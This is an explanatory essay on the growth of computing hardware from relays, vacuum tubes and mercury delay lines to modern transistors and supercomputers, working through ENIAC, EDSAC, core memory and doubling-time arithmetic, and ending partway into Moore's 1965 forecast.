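# Transistor counts, core counts and the growth of computing hardware over a human lifetime

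## Switches, memory, cores and doubling times

A digital computer represents information as patterns of two-valued signals, on or off, and transforms those patterns with large numbers of switches. A switch here is any device that lets one signal turn another on or off. In a relay, an electromagnet pulls a metal contact shut. In a vacuum tube, a voltage controls a stream of electrons through an evacuated glass bulb, and in a transistor, a voltage controls a current through a solid, now almost always silicon. A computer also needs memory to store the patterns until it uses them again. Engineers had worked out the logic of switches by the late 1930s, and it has hardly changed since, but the number, speed and price of the switches in a machine have changed enormously.

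Histories of that growth often start in February 1946, when J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly of the University of Pennsylvania publicly unveiled ENIAC, which *ENIAC Turns 75*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the first true computer. It used more than 17,000 vacuum tubes as switches, according to Magubane's *Penn’s ENIAC, the World’s First Electronic Computer, Turns 80* (2026). In November 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, ranked first in the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of supercomputers. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it has 13,789,440 cores and performs 2.198 × 10^18 calculations per second. A person born in 1946 turned eighty in 2026, so one lifetime covers nearly the whole history of electronic computing.

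A vacuum tube is one switch, while a single modern core contains many millions of switches. Dividing 13.8 million cores by 17,000 tubes gives about 800, which therefore greatly understates the growth in the number of parts in a computer.

### How switches combine bits

Two switches wired between a battery and a lamp can compute a logical operation. If the switches are in series (one after the other on the same wire), the lamp lights only when both are closed, so the circuit computes AND. If they are in parallel (on separate branches), the lamp lights when at least one is closed, so the circuit computes OR.

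Claude Shannon (1938), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, turned this observation into an algebra. The paper, which condensed his MIT master's thesis, assigns each switch a symbol, with 0 for a closed circuit and 1 for an open one. Engineers today mostly use the opposite convention, in which 1 means on. The paper proves that the rules for connecting switches exactly match the rules of symbolic logic, so a designer could simplify a circuit by manipulating equations on paper. Shannon also concluded that relays can automatically carry out any operation that a person can describe completely, in a finite number of steps, with words such as "if", "or" and "and".

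Shannon's last example was a circuit that adds. In binary notation every digit, or bit, is either 0 or 1, and adding two bits gives a sum digit and a carry.

| a | b | Carry (a AND b) | Sum digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The carry is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the AND operation. The sum digit is 1 when exactly one input is 1, the same logic as a hall light with a switch at each end. For longer numbers, the circuit repeats this column by column, and the carry from each column becomes a third input to the next, as in arithmetic on paper.

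Modern chips do the same with transistors, and the Oxford lecture *Transistors and logic gates* explains the construction. The usual transistor has a silicon channel with a terminal at each end, and a third terminal, insulated from the channel, that controls it. This control terminal is called the gate, but engineers also use "gate" for a whole circuit that performs one logical operation. An n-type transistor conducts when its control terminal is at the positive supply voltage, which stands for 1, and blocks when the terminal is at zero volts, which stands for 0. A p-type transistor does the reverse.

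An inverter consists of one p-type and one n-type transistor. When the input is 0, the p-type transistor connects the output to the power supply, so the output is 1. When the input is 1, the n-type transistor connects the output to ground, so the output is 0.

A two-input NAND gate has two n-types in series between the output and ground, and two p-types in parallel between the output and the supply. Each input controls one transistor of each type. When both inputs are 1, both n-types conduct and the output drops to 0. Otherwise, at least one n-type blocks the path to ground, at least one p-type conducts, and the output is 1. This is the inverse of AND, so adding an inverter produces an AND gate. The AND gate takes six transistors, four for the NAND and two for the inverter.

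NAND is a good gate to build first because NAND gates alone can produce all sixteen possible logical operations on two inputs, along with any operation on more inputs. The one-column adder in the table, for instance, needs four NAND gates and an inverter, or 18 transistors.

Each gate corrects small errors in its input voltage, so errors do not accumulate along a chain and a designer can connect as many gates as will fit. An input that is only roughly at zero or at the supply voltage still turns one transistor fully on and the other fully off, which puts the output very close to one of those two levels.

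### How switches keep bits

A switch can also hold a bit if its output feeds back to its input. Shannon described a relay version called a lock-in circuit. Pressing a start button sends current through the relay's coil, which closes the relay's contact. The closed contact gives the coil's current a second path, so the relay stays on after the button is released, until someone opens a separate stop switch. The relay's position therefore records that the button was pressed. Two transistor inverters connected in a ring, each driving the other, hold a bit in the same way, with a few more transistors to write and read it.

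Ten years later Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, adopted J. W. Tukey's word "bit" for the amount of information that a device with two stable positions can store. Each extra device doubles the number of possible states, so N devices have 2^N states and store N bits. Ten relays have 1,024 possible states, and 64 relays have about 1.8 × 10^19.

Memory can be built without switches, and some early machines stored bits as pulses of sound in mercury. Most memory today uses transistors, often far more than the logic that does the calculating. Including the memory chips can change a transistor count by a factor of ten or more, so a count is hard to use when it is unclear whether they are included.

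### Chips, processors, cores and FLOP/s

A chip is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer has formed many transistors and the wiring between them. Its transistor count is the number of transistors on it, and its transistor density is that count divided by its area in square millimetres. Density is a better guide than the count to how fine the manufacturing is, because a maker can always raise the count by making a bigger chip.

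A processor is the part of a computer that carries out a program's instructions. Early processors worked through one stream of instructions, while a modern one contains several units, called cores, that each work through their own stream. The online course *Understanding Supercomputing* lists perhaps two or four cores for a laptop or phone and hundreds for the graphics processor (GPU) of a games console. These figures are not directly comparable, because a core in a general-purpose processor (CPU) can run a whole program by itself, while what manufacturers count as a GPU core is often little more than one arithmetic unit.

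Processors work in steps timed by a regular electrical pulse, and the clock rate is the number of steps per second, in hertz. In 1952 Lee de Forest, who had invented the amplifying vacuum tube, put the transistor's limit at a few hundred thousand cycles per second. The Oxford lecture opens by quoting his view that this limit and the transistor's low power would "never permit its general replacement" of the tube. The supercomputing course's example, an AMD server processor, runs at 3.7 gigahertz, or 3.7 billion cycles per second, about ten thousand times de Forest's limit.

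A processor's clock rate doesn't measure how much work it does in each cycle. Scientific computing usually measures work in floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as 0.234 + 3.456. Computers store these numbers as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Speed is then measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Each core of the AMD processor can complete up to 16 of these operations per cycle, so at 3.7 billion cycles per second, each core's peak is 59.2 billion FLOP/s, or 59.2 gigaflop/s. Each larger prefix is a thousand times the one before, with tera for 10^12, peta for 10^15 and exa for 10^18.

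A FLOP/s figure also depends on precision, the number of bits that each number occupies. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a floating-point operation as an addition or multiplication of 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant decimal digits. AI systems mostly compute with 16 bits or fewer, and the common 16-bit formats keep only two to three decimal digits. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes fewer transistors and moves fewer bits, so the same chip can do many more operations per second at 16 bits than at 64. An AI system's exaflop/s figure may therefore not be directly comparable to a supercomputer's.

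### Parts, speed and cost

The number of parts, the speed of each part, the speed of the whole machine and the cost of an operation are separate quantities, and people often quote one as though it were another. LineShine's entry in the ranking contains enough figures to show how they are related.

TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores for the machine, the fastest supercomputer in the ranking. With 304 cores per processor, that makes 45,360 processors. They run at 1.55 gigahertz, less than half the clock rate of the AMD processor above. The machine's theoretical peak is 2,735.82 petaflop/s, or about 198 gigaflop/s per core, which at that clock rate means 128 operations per core per cycle. Intel's Itanium 2, an older processor from the ranking's explanatory page, ran at nearly the same rate, 1.5 gigahertz, but completed 4 operations per cycle, for a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. The newer core's peak is about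 33 times as high.

TOP500 (2026) calculates a computer's peak speed from its advertised clock rate, and no program can exceed it. The organisers rank machines by their measured speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the computer solves a very large system of linear equations. LineShine reached 2,198.40 petaflop/s on HPL, 80 percent of its peak. On another test, limited mainly by how fast data can move around the machine, it reached 22.0 petaflop/s, about a hundredth of its HPL result. TOP500 warns that Linpack gives only one point of reference and that buyers should test the programs they mean to run.

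Computing also uses energy and costs money. LineShine draws 42,220 kilowatts, or about 19 trillionths of a joule per operation at its measured speed. Transistor circuits draw power in proportion to how often their switches change state, so all computing on them uses some energy. At ten euro cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that the supercomputing course assumes for an older machine, the electricity would cost about 4,200 euros an hour, and one euro would buy nearly 2 × 10^18 operations. The machine and its building are an additional expense. A buyer with twice the money can double the number of parts and roughly double the machine's speed without any technical progress, but the cost per operation stays the same.

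### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Steady growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the handiest way to express its pace is the doubling time. If a quantity starts at N0 and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

N1 = N0 × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for T gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N1/N0),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a count rises from 1,000 to 8,000 in six years. The ratio is 8, ln 8 is 2.079 and ln 2 is 0.693, so T = 6 × 0.693 / 2.079 = 2 years. The steps confirm it: 2,000 after two years, 4,000 after four, 8,000 after six.

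Over eighty years, a small difference in doubling time makes a very large difference in the result. A quantity that doubles every two years doubles 40 times and ends about a trillion times as large. One that doubles every eighteen months doubles 53 times and ends about ten thousand times larger than that. Projecting a trend over decades therefore requires a fairly precise doubling time that stays constant.

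People measure factors this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a trillionfold increase is twelve of them. One order of magnitude is 3.32 doublings, and ten doublings (a factor of 1,024) are very close to three orders of magnitude.

An ordinary chart cannot show such growth usefully, because on a vertical axis that reaches 10^18, everything below about 10^16 lies flat along the bottom. A logarithmic chart spaces its axis by ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100, or from 10^17 to 10^18. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, steeper for a shorter doubling time, and a change of pace appears as a bend. The formula for T cannot show a change of pace, because it uses only the first and last values. A count that grew eightfold in one year and then stayed constant for five would still have a "doubling time" of two years. However, a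 logarithmic chart makes big absolute changes look small. On an axis that covers eighteen orders of magnitude, a machine twice as fast as its predecessor sits only slightly higher, although that doubling adds as much speed as all the earlier ones combined.

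## Relays, vacuum tubes and mercury delay lines

The earliest machines on a long chart of computing speed used moving metal parts as switches. In a relay, current through a coil magnetises an iron core, which attracts a small hinged arm that presses two contacts together. When the current stops, a spring pulls the arm back. The circuit through the contacts can feed the coils of other relays, so one relay can control many, and Shannon's rules for series and parallel switches apply directly.

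Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, completed the Z3 in Berlin in 1941. Its design was advanced, but it used relays for both arithmetic and memory, and relays were slow. A chart of early machines in TCMR's *A Companion to the Computer Pioneer Timeline* (1983) marks the Z3 as a floating-point machine, like today's supercomputers.

Harry Huskey, an American engineer who worked with Alan Turing in 1947, puts a relay's switching time at milliseconds and explains in *Hardware Components and Computer Design* that the delay comes from mechanical motion. The relay's arm has mass and starts from rest, so under a steady acceleration a it takes a time t = √(2d/a) to cross a gap d. To cross half a millimetre in 5 milliseconds, it must accelerate at 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity. Because of the square root, a relay ten times as fast needs a hundred times the acceleration,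 and one a thousand times as fast needs a million times. Lighter arms and smaller gaps help, but not nearly enough. The delays also add up when one relay has to wait for another. If a calculation needs ten relays to close in turn, at 5 milliseconds each, the machine can do it at most twenty times a second.

### Vacuum tubes and ENIAC

In a vacuum tube only electrons move. The triode, the simplest tube that can act as a switch, has three electrodes in an evacuated bulb. A heater makes the first, the cathode, hot enough to give off electrons, and the second, a plate at about 200 volts, attracts them. The third, the grid, is a fine structure between the other two. When the grid is sufficiently negative, it keeps the electrons at the cathode. When it is at the cathode's voltage, most of them pass through it to the plate.

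A resistor between the plate and its power supply turns this current into a voltage. In Huskey's example, 0.01 amperes flow through 2,000 ohms, so the output drops by 20 volts, from 200 to 180. A higher input gives a lower output, which makes the triode an inverter. Its output is far too high for the next tube's grid. One remedy is to connect two equal resistors in series from the plate to a −200 volt supply. The point between them is at 0 volts when the plate is at 200, and at −10 volts when the plate is at 180, which suits the next grid.

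A tube still takes time to switch, because the wires and electrodes at its output have to charge up. With resistance R and stray capacitance C, the output completes 63 percent of its change in a time RC and 95 percent in three times that. If the capacitance is 50 trillionths of a farad, RC with Huskey's resistor is 0.1 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the output has nearly settled after 0.3 microseconds. On these figures, a tube is more than ten thousand times as fast as a 5-millisecond relay. Huskey more cautiously says that tubes promised switching "hundreds or thousands of times faster".

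Two triodes that each drive the other's grid form a flip-flop, which holds one bit just as a ring of two transistor inverters does. ENIAC counted each decimal digit with a ring of ten flip-flops, exactly one of which was in the "marked" state. Every incoming pulse moved the mark one place along the ring, so seven pulses added 7, and a ring that went past nine sent a carry to the next ring. Ten rings and a sign counter made an accumulator, which stored a ten-digit number and added to it. Each of ENIAC's twenty accumulators used about 550 tubes.

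According to the War Department's press release for the unveiling, *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), ENIAC's oscillator produced 100,000 pulses a second and an addition took 20 pulse intervals, so the machine could do 5,000 successive additions a second. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), a history from the Army laboratory that ran the machine, reports that multiplying two ten-digit numbers took 2.6 milliseconds. That works out to about 385 multiplications a second, though the American Physical Society gives 360. The Army's contract eventually came to $486,804.22, or roughly $27 per tube.

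Sources differ on the number of tubes and the power. The press release gives 18,000 tubes, Weik's history gives 19,000, and Weik's earlier survey of 84 computers, *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955), gives 17,468. The last figure looks like an actual count and the others like round numbers, although engineers also kept modifying the machine. The release gives the power as 150 kilowatts, and Weik's history gives almost 200.

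Of ENIAC's 150 kilowatts, 80 heated the tubes, about 4.4 watts for each, even when the tube was idle. Another 20 kilowatts drove the blower that carried the heat away. If ENIAC did its additions one at a time, each used 30 joules.

Tubes also burn out, and ENIAC had 18,000 of them. If each had lasted 1,000 hours on average, one would have failed about every three minutes. Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, told Randall in an interview in *From ENIAC to Everyone* that a tube failed about every two days and that the team could locate it within 15 minutes. He said the popular story of a man who ran around with a box of tubes, replacing one every few minutes, was a myth. One failure every two days among 18,000 tubes is one per 36,000 tube-days, or roughly a century of tube operation per failure. The Computer History Museum attributes this reliability to strict design rules, under which the tubes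 ran well below their maximum voltages.

Eckert was describing his own machine, and Weik's history is less flattering about its first years at the Army's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland. Power cuts, summer heat and a shortage of good tubes caused long stoppages and kept error-free runs short. Reliability improved by early 1949, and during its last six years ENIAC ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week.

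Weik reports that ENIAC, when it was running, could calculate a shell's path over a 60-second flight in 30 seconds. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours, and a differential analyser, a mechanical machine that represented quantities by rotating shafts, took 15 minutes.

ENIAC could hold only twenty numbers that changed during a calculation. Its twenty accumulators used about 11,000 tubes, well over half the machine's total, and held the equivalent of fewer than 700 bits. That is around 16 tubes per bit, though the same tubes also did the adding. At that rate, a memory for a thousand numbers would have needed more than half a million tubes.

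Operators set up ENIAC's program with switches and cables instead of storing it in electronic memory, and changing to a new problem could take weeks of setup and checking. *Computers Then and Now*, Maurice Wilkes's Turing Award lecture (Wilkes, 1967), recalls how Eckert and Mauchly planned to solve this problem. In 1946, Wilkes, who was at Cambridge, received a telegram inviting him to a course at the Moore School in Philadelphia, where ENIAC stood. The instructors told the 28 students that they proposed to keep both numbers and instructions in one large memory, so that a new program could be stored as a set of pulses. The memory would hold these pulses as sound. Wilkes remembered some influential people objecting that it would not be reliable and that mixing instructions with numbers was "going against nature".

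### How mercury stored bits

The idea for mercury delay line memory came from radar, where Eckert had used tubes of mercury to delay a signal and so reduce noise on the displays, according to The Register (2013). Feeding the delayed signal straight back into the tube lets the tube store data. A train of pulses then circulates until something replaces it, and the presence or absence of a pulse at each position stands for 1 or 0.

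Wilkes went home and built EDSAC, which ran its first program on 6 May 1949. *The EDSAC* (1948), an internal report of the Cambridge Mathematical Laboratory, describes the memory in detail. Each unit, or tank, was a steel tube of mercury one inch across and roughly 5 feet 4 inches long, with a quartz crystal at each end.

An electrical pulse lasting 0.9 microseconds switches on an oscillation of 13.5 million cycles a second, so the first crystal receives a burst of about twelve cycles. Quartz is piezoelectric, meaning it changes shape slightly under a voltage and produces a voltage when squeezed. The crystal therefore vibrates and sends a burst of ultrasound into the mercury. The burst travels down the tube at about 1,450 metres per second and shakes the second crystal, which turns the vibration back into an electrical signal. Mercury suits this job because its acoustic properties are close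 to those of quartz, so relatively little of the sound bounces back where the two meet.

The signal that comes out is weak and smeared. An amplifier makes it stronger but does not restore its shape, so with amplification alone the pulses would run into one another after a few hundred trips. EDSAC therefore used each arriving pulse only to open an electronic gate, which let a fresh pulse from the machine's master clock through to the first crystal. If no pulse arrived, the gate stayed shut. Replacing the pulses on every trip kept small errors in timing and shape from accumulating. A chain of transistor gates stays accurate for much the same reason.

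To read a number, the machine opened another gate at the right moment and copied the pulses as they passed, leaving the originals in circulation. To write one, it blocked the old number's pulses as they returned and let the new pulses in instead.

The capacity of a line is the number of pulses that fit into it at once:

capacity = transit time / time per bit = (length / speed of sound) × pulse rate.

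An EDSAC tank was 5 feet 4 inches long, or 1.626 metres. Sound travels through mercury at 1,450 metres per second, so it crosses the tank in 1.626 / 1,450 = 0.001121 seconds, or 1,121 microseconds. The clock sent 500,000 pulses a second, one every 2 microseconds, so the tank should hold 1,121 / 2, or about 561 bits.

The tank actually held 576 bits. It had to delay every pulse by exactly sixteen numbers of 36 pulse positions each, or 1.152 milliseconds. At 1,450 metres per second, that delay requires 1.67 metres of mercury, nearly 5 feet 6 inches. The length given in the report is approximate, and the speed of sound varies a little with temperature, so a gap of 3 percent is not surprising. Successive bits were 2.9 millimetres apart in the mercury, and each 36-position number took up about 10 centimetres.

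The design had 32 tanks for 512 numbers, but the second 16 tanks were not used until 1952. Together, the 32 tanks held 18,432 pulse positions, a little over two kilobytes in modern units. Huskey estimates that a line holding about a thousand bits needed fewer than ten tubes, or less than a hundredth of a tube per bit, compared with about 16 tubes per bit in ENIAC's accumulators.

The arithmetic also took fewer tubes, because the bits came out of the mercury one at a time. A machine that adds all the digits of two numbers at once needs a separate adding circuit for every column. EDSAC had a single adder, which received the two numbers lowest digits first. A carry was delayed by one pulse interval and then added to the next column. This method was slower, since a full-length number took 72 microseconds to pass through. According to Wilkes, Turing grew so used to numbers in this order that he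 once multiplied decimal numbers backwards on a blackboard, and the audience could not follow until they noticed.

Wilkes said that the new principles promised computers more powerful than ENIAC with a tenth of the equipment. According to the Science Museum Group's *Short mercury delay tube from the electronic computer EDSAC, 1946-1958*, EDSAC had 3,000 valves, the British word for tubes, about a sixth of ENIAC's number. The US National Bureau of Standards completed SEAC in 1950. A report from NIST, the bureau's successor, describes it as a "stopgap" for government users whose commercial machines were late. The chapter *Storage* in Weik's survey gives SEAC 1,424 tubes, a twelfth of ENIAC's 17,468. But much of SEAC's logic was done by about 15,800 germanium diodes, small crystal components that pass current in only one direction, so the tube count alone exaggerates how much simpler the machine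 was.

Mercury memory was also used in the first UNIVAC, which Eckert and Mauchly's company designed for sale and which reached the US Census Bureau in 1951. Each of its seven memory units had 18 tubes of mercury that together weighed nearly 800 pounds, according to the Computer History Museum's *1949*. The main store held 1,000 words, the groups of bits that a computer stores and fetches as a unit. Each word held twelve characters, so the memory hardware weighed nearly half a pound per character. Weik's UNIVAC entry lists a price of about $950,000 for a basic system and a total of 22 built by the time it was written.

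### Waiting for the right word

A delay line can be read only in order. If the word the machine needs has just gone past, the machine has to wait until it comes round again.

Suppose that a line holds n words, that each takes a time w to come out, and that the machine asks for one of them at random as a new word is about to emerge. The wanted word may be the next one, in which case it has fully arrived after w. It may be the second, after 2w, and so on up to nw. All n cases are equally likely, so the average is

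(w + 2w + … + nw) / n = w(n + 1) / 2,

which is slightly more than half of a full circulation. For EDSAC, n is 16 and w is 72 microseconds, so an average access took 612 microseconds and the slowest took 1,152.

Published figures agree with the formula. In EDVAC, the Moore School's own delay-line computer, data took 384 microseconds to circulate through a line. Weik's survey lists EDVAC's shortest access time as 48 microseconds, which implies eight words to a line. The average should then be 48 × 4.5 = 216 microseconds, which is the survey's figure for SEAC, a machine of similar design. UNIVAC's average was 222 microseconds and its maximum about 400.

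Shorter lines reduced the wait, but each line needed its own crystals, amplifier and gates, so the same capacity took more equipment. Only a higher pulse rate could increase a line's capacity without lengthening the wait, and that required faster circuits. UNIVAC ran at 2.25 million pulses a second, more than four times EDSAC's rate.

In practice, programmers usually noticed the maximum wait more than the average. EDSAC took its instructions from consecutive positions. The next instruction had usually gone by while the machine was fetching and adding a number, so the machine waited almost a full circulation for it to come around again. Huskey notes that every instruction on such computers took at least one memory cycle. At 1.152 milliseconds per cycle, that limits EDSAC to about 870 instructions a second, and the Computer History Museum's *EDSAC mercury memory tank cover* gives its actual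 speed as 700 additions a second. Each addition therefore took about 1,430 microseconds, including the 72 the number took to pass through the adder. ENIAC added seven times as fast, but EDSAC could read a new program from paper tape.

Programmers could avoid much of this waiting by storing the next instruction where it would emerge just as the machine became ready for it. Suppose a line holds 32 words, and the machine needs four word times to carry out an instruction after it emerges. If the next instruction is in the adjacent position, it will not return until 33 word times after the first. Placing it five positions along brings it out after five word times, so the program runs more than six times as fast. Numbers also had to be well placed, and the best positions soon filled up, so programmers had to plan the timing of each program carefully.

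This was "optimum coding", and Turing was one of its pioneers. He designed the ACE, a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, around it. Every instruction in the ACE family of machines included the location and timing of the next one. His 1946 proposal also included 50 small stores of one word each for numbers in constant use. At the planned rate of a million pulses a second, a 32-bit word in one of these stores takes up less than 5 centimetres of mercury and comes round every 32 microseconds.

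Wilkes rejected optimum coding. He felt that "this kind of human ingenuity was misplaced as a long-term investment", because memories with direct access to any word were bound to arrive, as they did within a few years. Until then, the Cambridge machine ran a good deal slower than it could have, but its programs were simpler. Optimum coding also remained in use for a while after mercury delay lines. Huskey applied it to the Bendix G15, a commercial computer whose memory was a rotating magnetic drum. It saved more time there, because each track held over a hundred words and the waits were longer.

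Temperature caused another problem because it changes the speed of sound in mercury, and the clock has to match the tank's delay to within a fraction of a pulse. With 576 pulses in the tube, a change in speed of one part in 576, or 0.17 percent, moves every pulse into its neighbour's place. EDSAC's designers kept all the tanks at the same temperature as each other and used an additional tank of mercury to set the clock rate, which was easier than holding the tanks at a fixed temperature. When warm mercury slowed the pulses, the clock slowed as well, so each tank still held exactly 576.

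A liquid in which the speed of sound did not depend on temperature would have removed the difficulty. In 1947, when engineers were discussing cheaper substitutes for mercury, Turing recommended gin. According to Wilkes, Turing reasoned that gin contains alcohol and water in just the right proportions to keep the speed of sound constant around room temperature. EDSAC still used mercury, but the idea is correct in principle. Warming makes sound travel faster in water and slower in alcohol, so the effects cancel in some mixture of the two.

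### Williams tubes and magnetic cores

F. C. Williams at the University of Manchester stored bits on the screen of a cathode-ray tube, the kind used in television sets, so that a circuit could read any bit without waiting for others to go first. When the tube's electron beam strikes a spot on the screen, it knocks other electrons loose and leaves the spot charged. A circuit can move or switch the beam slightly to leave one of two charge patterns, for 0 and 1. To read the spot, the circuit aims the beam at it again, and a metal plate on the outside of the glass picks up a small signal that depends on the pattern. Reading disturbs the charge, which also leaks away by itself within a fraction of a second, so the circuits have to keep rewriting the whole screen.

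The electron beam in a cathode-ray tube has almost no inertia, so a change of voltage can steer it to any spot in the same short time. By June 1948 Williams's small experimental computer at Manchester was using such a tube as its memory, though it handled the bits of a word one after another. The computer that John von Neumann's group built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had a separate tube for each of the 40 bits in a word, with 1,024 spots on each tube, and read all 40 bits together in about 25 microseconds. Other machines took as little as 8 microseconds.

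Williams tubes were unreliable. They needed high voltages, and a blemish on the screen could corrupt the bits stored there. Magnetic cores, tiny rings of a magnetic ceramic called ferrite, replaced them. Each core holds one bit as the direction of its magnetism, clockwise or anticlockwise, and keeps it even when the power is off. Only a strong enough current in a wire through the ring can reverse the direction.

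That threshold made it possible to select a core using few wires. In a square grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, a wire runs through each row and each column. The computer sends a current through one row wire and one column wire, each too weak to reverse a core by itself. Only the core where the two wires cross receives enough current to reverse. With 64 wires, the computer can select any of 1,024 cores, and it takes the same time for each. A stack of these grids, one for each bit in a word, stores whole words.

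Another wire, used for reading, passes through all the cores in a grid. To read a core, the computer drives it towards 1. If the core held 0, its magnetism reverses and produces a pulse in the reading wire. If it already held 1, almost nothing happens. Either way the core now holds 1, so the circuits must restore any 0 they have just read.

ENIAC received 100 words of core memory in July 1953, five times its original storage. Weik calls this the first operational unit of its kind. Brenner, in *The Computing Revolution and the Physics Community*, says the Atlas II of 1954 was the first computer to use core memory, but Weik's date is earlier and comes from the laboratory that owned ENIAC. By 1956 IBM's 704 could have 32,768 words of 36 bits each, which required nearly 1.2 million cores. This memory cost over a million dollars, or about a dollar per bit.

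| Computer | Memory | Capacity in words | Time to reach a word, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | vacuum tubes | 20 | 200 |
| EDSAC, 1949 | mercury | 512 | 612 on average |
| UNIVAC, 1951 | mercury | 1,000 | 222 on average |
| Princeton computer, 1952 | Williams tubes | 1,024 | 25 |
| UNIVAC II | cores | 2,000 to 10,000 | 40 |
| IBM 704 | cores | up to 32,768 | 12 |

The EDSAC entry covers all 32 tanks and uses the average calculated above. Most of the other times come from Weik's survey, in which Weik warns that makers defined access time differently, so small differences mean little.

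UNIVAC and its successor allow a direct comparison of mercury delay lines and magnetic cores, because very little else changed between them. Both ran at 2.25 million pulses a second and took 120 microseconds to add. Fetching a number and adding it took 342 microseconds on average with mercury and 160 with cores, making the operation more than twice as fast. The price of a basic system rose by only about 8 percent, to $1,025,000.

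Weik's survey scores memory by the base-10 logarithm of its capacity in bits divided by its access time in seconds, so each extra point is a tenfold increase in that ratio. Music boxes, which store tunes as pins on a cylinder, score two or three, and relay memories about four. ENIAC's accumulators reach 6.1, mercury delay lines in machines such as UNIVAC and SEAC about 8, Williams tubes 9.2 to 10, and cores about 10.5, which the survey calls the present ceiling. It says that going much further would require "tremendous strides", and gives the example of a score of 12, equivalent to a million bits with an access time of one microsecond. The IBM 704's largest memory, with 1.18 million bits and an access time of 12 microseconds, already scores 11.0.

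## From single transistors to chips with hundreds of billions

Every vacuum tube needed its own heater, and someone had to thread wires through every magnetic core. Transistors needed no heater. Integrated circuits, or chips, then eliminated most of the handwork, so the number of switches in a machine no longer depended on how many parts people could assemble.

### How a field-effect transistor switches

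Pure silicon conducts poorly because nearly all its outer electrons are held in bonds. A phosphorus atom has one more outer electron than a silicon atom, so adding a trace of phosphorus leaves some electrons free to move. The result is called n-type silicon. A boron atom has one fewer outer electron than a silicon atom, so adding a trace of boron leaves gaps, called holes, that behave like mobile positive charges. This is p-type silicon. Where the two types meet, current passes easily in only one direction.

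An n-type field-effect transistor has two n-type regions, the source and the drain, a short distance apart in p-type silicon. A current from one to the other would have to cross two boundaries that face opposite ways, and one of them always blocks it. The gate, a strip of conductor on a very thin layer of insulator, lies over the gap. A positive voltage on the gate repels the holes beneath it and attracts electrons. Above a threshold voltage, enough electrons collect to form a thin continuous layer from source to drain, and the transistor conducts. When the gate returns to zero volts, the layer disperses. A p-type transistor works the same way with the charges reversed.

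The gate works only through its electric field, and almost no current leaks through the insulator, so a circuit switches the transistor by adding or removing charge on the gate. Smaller transistors switch faster. At a given voltage, halving the channel's length halves the distance electrons travel and doubles the field that pushes them, so they cross in about a quarter of the time. A smaller gate also needs less charge. Until about 2005, engineers could therefore shrink transistors and run them faster at the same power per unit of area, a rule known as Dennard scaling.

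The first transistor computers used kinds of transistor other than the field-effect transistor. Bell Labs made a transistor in 1947 by pressing two metal points onto a piece of germanium, and in most transistors of the 1950s a small current, rather than an electric field, controlled a larger current. Field-effect transistors took over later, mainly because they are easy to make in large numbers.

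### From soldered parts to printed circuits

An experimental computer running at the University of Manchester in 1953 had 92 transistors and 550 diodes. IBM's 7070, announced five years later, had about 30,000 transistors and 22,000 diodes on some 14,000 plug-in cards. A transistor has three leads and a diode has two, so the 7070's had about 134,000 leads to solder, not counting resistors or the wires between cards.

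Suppose one soldered joint in 100,000 is bad. A machine with 134,000 joints then has 1.34 bad ones on average, and the chance that it has none is e^−1.34, or 26 percent. A machine with ten times as many joints has 13.4 bad ones on average and about one chance in 660,000 of having none. Technicians can find and repair thirteen faults, but joints also fail in use, and the cost of assembly rises with every part. Long wires also slow the machine, since no signal travels more than 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Jack Morton of Bell Labs called the problem the "tyranny of numbers".

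Designers responded by using as few transistors as they could. The PDP-8, a small computer that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1965, had 1,409 transistors and more than 10,000 diodes, which were cheaper.

Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian company that eight engineers founded in 1957, solved this problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015), they had left William Shockley's firm because of his manipulative and paranoid behaviour. Their method, the planar process, builds components into the flat surface of a silicon disc, or wafer. The manufacturer heats the wafer in oxygen to form a coat of silicon dioxide, then adds a light-sensitive film. Light shines onto the film through a mask patterned with one layer of the circuit. A developer washes away part of the film, and acid removes the oxide beneath the gaps. Phosphorus or boron then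 diffuses into the bare silicon, while the remaining oxide blocks it elsewhere. More masks define more layers. Finally, the manufacturer covers the wafer with metal and uses the same photographic steps to cut the metal into wires.

Robert Noyce, one of the eight founders, patented the use of this process for whole circuits in 1959, according to Salem Press. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had demonstrated an integrated circuit the year before, but unlike Noyce's, it used fine gold wires, attached by hand, to join its parts.

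One flash of light exposes every component under the mask, so a pattern with a thousand transistors takes no longer to expose than one with ten. The connections inside the chip also need no solder. By 1965 the Apollo programme had shown that complete integrated circuits failed no more often than the best individual transistors, so a machine made of fifty-component circuits would have about a fiftieth as many parts that could fail.

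### Moore's forecast of 1965

Gordon Moore, another of Fairchild's founders, directed its research. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) extrapolated the number of components per circuit at which each component costs least, counting resistors and diodes as well as transistors. Popular versions of Moore's law usually leave out this quantity, which is different from the largest number of components that anyone could fit on a chip.

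A simple circuit needs almost the same piece of silicon and the same package as a more complex one, so adding components spreads that cost over more of them. But each added component also raises the chance of a defect, and one defect can ruin the chip, which pushes up the cost per component.

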